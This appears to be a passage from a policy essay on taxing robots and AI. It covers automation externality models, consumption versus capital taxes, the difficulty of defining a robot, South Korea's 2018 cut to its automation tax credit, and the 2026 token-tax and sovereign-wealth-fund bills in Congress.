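In the paper's illustrative case, with the wage set at $100, AI can do a task for $30, which saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates loses only $5. Each further task is harder to automate, which adds $1 of cost for every percent of tasks the firm has already automated. The firm stops when this added cost reaches $65, at 65 percent of its tasks. If all seven firms decided together,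 they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35 percent.

If only one firm holds back from automating, it gives up the savings and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs. The problem gets worse with more competitors. A monopolist avoids the problem because it would bear the whole loss from its own layoffs.

A proportional tax on profit changes nothing here. The firm now maximises (1 − t) × profit, where t is the tax rate, and whatever gives it the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax. A charge for each automated task does change the decision. The right charge is

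L × (1 − 1/N)

where L is the industry's lost sales per automated task and N is the number of firms. In the example this is $30, the part of the loss that falls on the other six firms. The firm then gains $70 − $30 − $5 = $35 before the extra cost of automating, so it stops at 35 percent.

The result for profit taxes holds under expensing. With slower deductions, a profit tax would reduce automation somewhat.

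The case for the charge depends mostly on how much of their income displaced workers recover. If their new jobs pay as well as the old ones, the industry loses no sales and the government has nothing to correct. If the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect workers to recover only part of their income, because past layoffs caused large and lasting losses. But they accept that the clearest evidence for their theory would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would require more displacement than had happened when they wrote. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower household consumption, depending on productivity, retraining and who owns the machines. A rough comparison with current data puts the United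 States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

The model's measure of the loss is also open to question. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount whether people or machines do the work. When spending falls, prices fall, and customers get the same goods for less. The model counts the revenue that firms lose but not what their customers gain. Automating 35 percent of tasks is therefore best for the firms as a group, but the best level for the country could be higher. The model also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when total spending weakens. Even if the firms' owners spent half their profits on the industry's goods, each firm in the example would still automate about 61 percent of its tasks.

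### Replacing lost revenue

Automation does not necessarily reduce tax revenue. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, it raises output and total revenue, so there is no shortfall for a robot tax to fill. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a more extreme future in which wages become a small part of income. The most that a tax on labour can then raise, as a share of output, is

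(1 − k) / (1 + e × (1 − k))

where k is capital's share of income and e is the elasticity of labour supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 50 percent of output when capital receives a third of income, and less than 10 percent when it receives nine tenths.

They would move first from labour taxes to consumption taxes. A consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it taxes rich people who do not work but does not penalise saving. The government can make the system progressive by returning the money in equal payments to everyone. By their rough calculation, a US consumption tax would need a rate of 37.5 percent to replace all other taxes. It would still reduce the reward for work, because workers pay it when they spend their wages, and a sudden increase would hurt people who live on their savings.

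By the same reasoning, a token tax is acceptable if it covers only AI that people buy for their own use. A tax on the robots or computing power that firms use in production falls on inputs, so Korinek and Lockwood would use it only if evasion or other practical problems limited consumption taxes.

They would tax the accumulation of AI systems themselves much later, if those systems came to own most capital and reinvested the returns for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. A government would have to decide how much of the capital to take for people now and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of that capital a year, the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. Under a different assumption about people's willingness to wait, and with capital that returns 20 percent a year,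 the best tax is about 11 percent.

Once AI can do all essential work, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka would rely instead on broad capital taxes or shared ownership (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). They expect most income to go to the owners of computers and robots by then. The choice depends partly on whether those owners spend the money, because a consumption tax doesn't reach income that is reinvested indefinitely.

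### Deciding what counts as a robot

Summers also asked why a government would single out robots. Boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking have replaced workers too, and vaccines reduce the need for medical staff. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) notes that "robot" has no firm definition. Supporters of a small tax can reply that their models cover more than robots in the everyday sense. Guerreiro and colleagues use the word for any input that replaces routine workers and complements other workers, although tax officials would then have to work out which inputs fit that definition.

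The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb support Katz's doubts about this. They argue that the same technology often replaces some people's skills and helps other people do more. For example, navigation software automated the knowledge of streets that had made experienced taxi drivers valuable, which allowed many people without that knowledge to drive for a living. Labelling the software as either replacing or helping workers would be wrong for one of these groups.

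Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. For example, a warehouse might describe its sorting robots as part of a conveyor system. Tax codes already sort equipment into classes for depreciation, so officials can make some distinctions. But those classes are based on the type of machine, and an automation tax depends on the machine's effect on jobs, which a software update can change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that officials use payroll records, purchase records and audits. These might identify a firm that buys AI and cuts its staff, but they would be of little use for assessing a new firm that never hired anyone. A broad incentive such as Brynjolfsson's does not require officials to classify machines this way.

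Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, proposes taxing the work a robot does rather than the robot itself. A firm would pay tax on an imputed wage, the amount it would have paid a person to do the same job. Switzerland has long taxed homeowners in a similar way, on the rent their homes could earn.

The worker in the earlier example earns $100 and costs $107.65 with the employer's payroll tax. A firm would rather buy a machine that does the job for $103, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. A 7.65 percent tax on the worker's imputed $100 wage raises the machine's cost to $110.65, and the firm keeps the worker. If AI can do the job for $20, the tax raises its cost to $27.65. The firm still automates, but the government collects as much as it did from the employer's share of the payroll tax. At this rate, the tax would deter only the automation that the payroll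 tax had made profitable.

A robot tax based on what a human would earn for the same work is hard to apply because officials need a human job for comparison. An AI system may answer thousands of questions that no firm would have paid a person to answer. Once machines have done a job for years, there may be no current wage for it.

### Supply chains and foreign competition

Taxes on inputs build up as firms sell to one another. With a 5 percent tax on AI services, a data company pays $105 for $100 worth of AI. If it sells the result at cost to a software company as another AI service, the software company pays $110.25. If the software company then sells to a bank on the same terms, the bank pays $115.76, an effective tax of nearly 16 percent. A bank that did all the processing itself would pay $105. The tax therefore favours large firms that can make their own inputs.

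A value-added tax avoids building up along the supply chain by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. But refunding a robot tax in this way would remove any reason to automate less, because the tax would no longer cost the firm anything. This design suits a government that wants revenue, but not one that wants to slow the displacement of workers. A charge on the firm that displaces the workers would build up less, but officials would have to measure displacement.

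A tax in one country can also push automation abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who model a single closed industry, suggest addressing this with international coordination or border charges like those in carbon policy. The French study that Katz cited suggests that foreign competition may even reverse the effect on jobs, so a robot tax could reduce employment in a car factory. A government could exempt industries that compete with foreign firms, but those industries use many of the robots, so the exemption would shrink the tax considerably. AI in shops and clinics would be easier to tax without losing work to other countries, because their customers are nearby. But firms can buy much of their office work from foreign suppliers that use untaxed AI.

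## What has been proposed, and has any government taxed robots?

No national government is known to have put a special tax on robots. South Korea came closest in 2018, when it cut a tax credit for automation equipment. In 2026 the debate moved from robots to AI, and members of Congress introduced several bills to tax the companies that sell it.

### Gates and the European Parliament in 2017

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, first proposed taxing robots in February 2017, in an interview published as Kevin Delaney's *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*. Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax on that income, and he thought governments should tax a robot that does the same work "at a similar level". He gave no rate and did not define a robot.

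Gates wanted to slow automation as well as raise money. He expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within about 20 years. Slowing adoption somewhat would let governments find out which retraining programmes work and which communities need help. The money would pay for people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. He wanted governments to direct this work because he did not think businesses would reduce inequality by themselves. He also preferred a tax to banning some kinds of automation.

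A tax at a similar level would do more than remove the existing bias. At the rates used earlier (15.3 percent payroll tax and about 10 percent income tax), the taxes on $50,000 of wages come to about $12,650 a year. The employer pays $3,825 of that on top of the wage, so the worker costs $53,825. A firm that owed the full $12,650 on a robot would prefer the robot only if it cost less than $41,175 a year before the tax. If wages stayed the same, the tax would preserve some jobs that a machine could do up to 23.5 percent more cheaply.

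The proposal that EU lawmakers rejected on 16 February, just before the interview appeared, was milder than the tax on robot owners that Delaney describes. It came from a draft report on robotics that Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote in May 2016. She suggested considering whether companies should have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. She also wanted member states to seriously consider a basic income. Her draft did not set a tax rate or settle who would pay.

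The Parliament dropped both ideas and adopted the rest by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Most of the resolution was about safety, ethics and liability for harm caused by robots. Delvaux said afterwards she was concerned that conservative and liberal members had refused to take account of possible job losses. The Parliament left out a passage about tax, and it only asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots in the long run. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, overstates both points by describing the resolution as opposing a robot tax and officially making AI robots "electronic persons".

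Even with Delvaux's passage, the resolution could not have created a tax. It was a request to the Commission, which proposes EU laws. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government, and the Parliament is only consulted. National governments could have taxed robots whatever the Parliament decided.

### South Korea's smaller subsidy

South Korea had long let companies subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their corporate tax. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. That August the government proposed extending it for two years while cutting it by up to 2 percentage points, as Yoon reported. The rate fell from 3 to 1 percent for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for mid-sized ones, and stayed at 7 percent for small ones, according to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion piece by two opponents of robot taxes.

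Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) lists the same reduced rates, so ITIF is probably mistaken in reporting a fall from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. The reform raised the price of a robot by about 2 percent. This is half the increase that ITIF's figures imply, and about a third of the increase needed to tax American equipment at the same rate as labour.

Suppose a large company buys a robot for 100 million won. The reform cut its tax credit from 3 million won to 1 million, raising the robot's cost after the credit from 97 million to 99 million. The government still paid part of the price, and a company that kept its old robots owed nothing extra, so the reform was a cut in a subsidy. But for a company deciding whether to buy a robot, losing 2 million won of credit is the same as paying 2 million won of tax, so the reform can serve as a test of a small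 robot tax.

The cut was also short-lived. According to Deloitte's survey, the government raised the credit for 2020 to 2 percent for large companies, 5 percent for mid-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones, and kept the rates for mid-sized and small companies through 2021. Mid-sized companies were back at their old rate after two years. In 2021 the government merged this credit with others into a general investment credit.

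A 2024 study by DongIk Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach tried to measure the policy's effects. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, summarise it as suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. But they describe the policy as both a "robot tax" and a tax credit for automation, so their summary does not make clear whether the credit or the cut would create the jobs, which supporters of robot taxes would want to know.

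The study by Holtmann and colleagues is more informative. Besides comparing more and less affected industries within Korea, they compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan and found that robot installations fell by 28 percent relative to Japan after the reform. They also found that affected firms reduced their investment by about 3 percent of their total assets relative to unaffected firms. The company data do not separate robots from other assets, so the 3 percent figure covers all types of investment.

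The evidence on jobs weakened between versions. The 2025 abstract reports that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, a chapter of the dissertation *Essays on the real effects of Taxation*, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Employment rose only among firms that could easily raise money, while firms short of money invested less. The firms that could easily raise money also did better on sales and profit, which suggests that the credit had encouraged them to buy robots they did not need.

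A 28 percent fall is surprisingly large for a 2 percent rise in price, especially as small firms kept their full credit. Other differences between Korea and Japan may explain some of it. South Korea also raised its minimum wage by about 16 percent in 2018, which burdened small firms more, and raised the top corporate tax rate from 22 to 25 percent, which affected only the largest. Both changes could distort a comparison between large and small firms. I trust the direction of the effect on robots more than its size, and the study gives little reason to expect a small robot tax to create many jobs.

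### The proposals of 2026

Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay on AI, arguing that payroll tax and immediate write-offs for robots mean "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates wants to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education. He accepts that the tax would cause some inefficiency, but thinks a society made richer by AI could afford it to keep people employed.

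Gates later suggested defining a unit of labour and charging the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot does the work, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). This is lighter than the 2017 proposal because it leaves out income tax. It is close to Oberson's tax on imputed wages and has the same weakness, since officials would have to decide how many units of labour an AI system performs. Gates told Axios, for *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, that this would be a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime.

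Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Gates about AI's effect on employment. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because companies that become more productive usually expand and hire, as Pringle reports in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026). The American factories that bought more equipment under bonus depreciation did hire more people, which fits his view, but they were buying ordinary machinery. Huang does not object to taxes in general, but a token tax would probably reduce Nvidia's sales of chips to AI companies.

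Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a token tax in the House on 6 August. Under his *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), large AI companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

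For most sales, Casar's proposed tax would be a revenue tax. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at their full value would pay the higher of $2 million on the tokens and $3 million on the revenue. The token charge would apply only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for example when the company gives them away with another product. Casar told the New York Times that he taxes the higher of the two so that companies cannot avoid the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

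In the same interview he answered the objection that taxing an input is less efficient than taxing profits by arguing that AI use should grow as AI displaces workers, whereas profits may have nothing to do with AI. He had also argued in an earlier article, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), that employers may dismiss people before AI companies make any profit. These are good reasons to expect the revenue to arrive early, but they do not show that the tax would slow automation much. If AI does a $100 task for $20 and the seller passes on the whole 3 percent tax, the price rises only to $20.60.

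Tying the rate to unemployment is also imprecise. Unemployment rises in ordinary recessions, when AI may have nothing to do with it, and people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead make the public a part-owner of AI and robotics companies. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of its equity, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and appoint directors, and Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and services such as health care.

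This would not discourage a supermarket from replacing its cashiers, because the supermarket would pay nothing, but it could discourage investment in AI companies. Whenever a company issued more shares after the first payment, it would have to give the Treasury a matching number free, which would make raising money from new shareholders expensive.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a policy paper in April 2026. According to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), it proposed higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, levies on returns from AI, and incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Sanders cites the fund proposal in his bill as industry support, though a company can favour such a fund without wanting to hand over half its shares. ITIF accepts that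 governments may need to rethink taxes on profits and capital gains, but opposes taxing tokens or computing power because that makes AI more expensive to adopt.

None of these proposals has become law. The House referred Casar's bill to two committees. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. OpenAI's paper is only a set of suggestions. Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills have an advantage over other AI legislation because they can pass the Senate with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

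States have moved faster, but to tax electricity rather than robots. Virginia lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax makes computing more expensive whether or not the computing replaces workers.

### What each tax would measure

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by what the government taxes and who pays. The table compares the five that matter most for automation.

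| Tax base | Who pays | What officials can measure | How companies can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Employers that use them | Purchases, but not the jobs replaced | Relabel machines, or move production abroad |
| Tokens | AI companies, or firms that run their own models | Token counts and sales | Redefine tokens, bundle AI with other products, or run models privately |
| Computing power | Data centre operators | Electricity use and chip purchases | Move the computing abroad, or use more efficient models |
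| Investment write-offs | Firms that buy equipment and software | Deductions already on tax returns | Rent the equipment or buy AI as a service |
| Profits | Profitable companies | Profits already on tax returns | Shift profits abroad, or borrow more |

A flat tax on tokens would fall very unevenly, although tokens look easy to tax because AI companies already count them to bill customers. A tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a model that charges 50 cents per million, but add only 4 percent to the price of one that charges $25. Casar's proposal avoids this by taxing value rather than the number of tokens. It also covers some transactions between related companies, which makes it harder for an AI developer to cut its tax by selling cheaply to its own subsidiary.

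Models that anyone can download are harder to tax by the token, because a bank that runs one on its own computers doesn't buy tokens. Casar would instead tax the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would then have to establish why the bank's staff had shrunk, a difficulty that a tax on tokens was supposed to avoid.

Computing power is easier to observe because utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen note that AI is still hard to separate from other uses of the same data centre. Slower write-offs need no new measurements, but would mostly affect companies that own equipment. A firm that rents AI by the token can deduct the fee as an ordinary business expense, so it would be affected only if the data centre's owner raised prices.

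### How much money AI taxes could raise

Few sponsors have published revenue estimates. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, expects her proposed tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centre electricity to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable electricity. Casar's starting rate of 3 percent would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI sales. That would pay 60,000 people $50,000 each, with nothing left for building materials or administration. A jobs programme for millions would need much higher rates or a far larger AI industry.

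The tax base is small because AI is cheap compared with the labour it replaces. When AI takes over a $100 task for $20, the government loses $15.30 in payroll tax and about $10 in income tax. Casar's tax would recover 60 cents. Recovering the payroll tax alone would require a 76.5 percent tax on AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, and will be needed if they are right. But revenue grows only if spending on AI grows. If competition cuts the price of the task from $20 to $2, the tax would raise 6 cents for the same lost job.

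Most of the gain in this example goes to the firm that uses AI, which saves $87.65, including its share of the payroll tax. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the existing 21 percent corporate tax takes $18.41, which replaces almost three quarters of the lost revenue. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, the gain goes to customers instead, and only a consumption tax would capture it.

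Profit taxes work less well on the AI developers themselves. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Sanders's fund would acquire its shares even if the companies were unprofitable. For every $1 trillion of company value, it would hold $500 billion and could distribute $25 billion a year, or roughly $70 per American. But it might have to wait for the cash, because companies without profits rarely pay dividends and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares.
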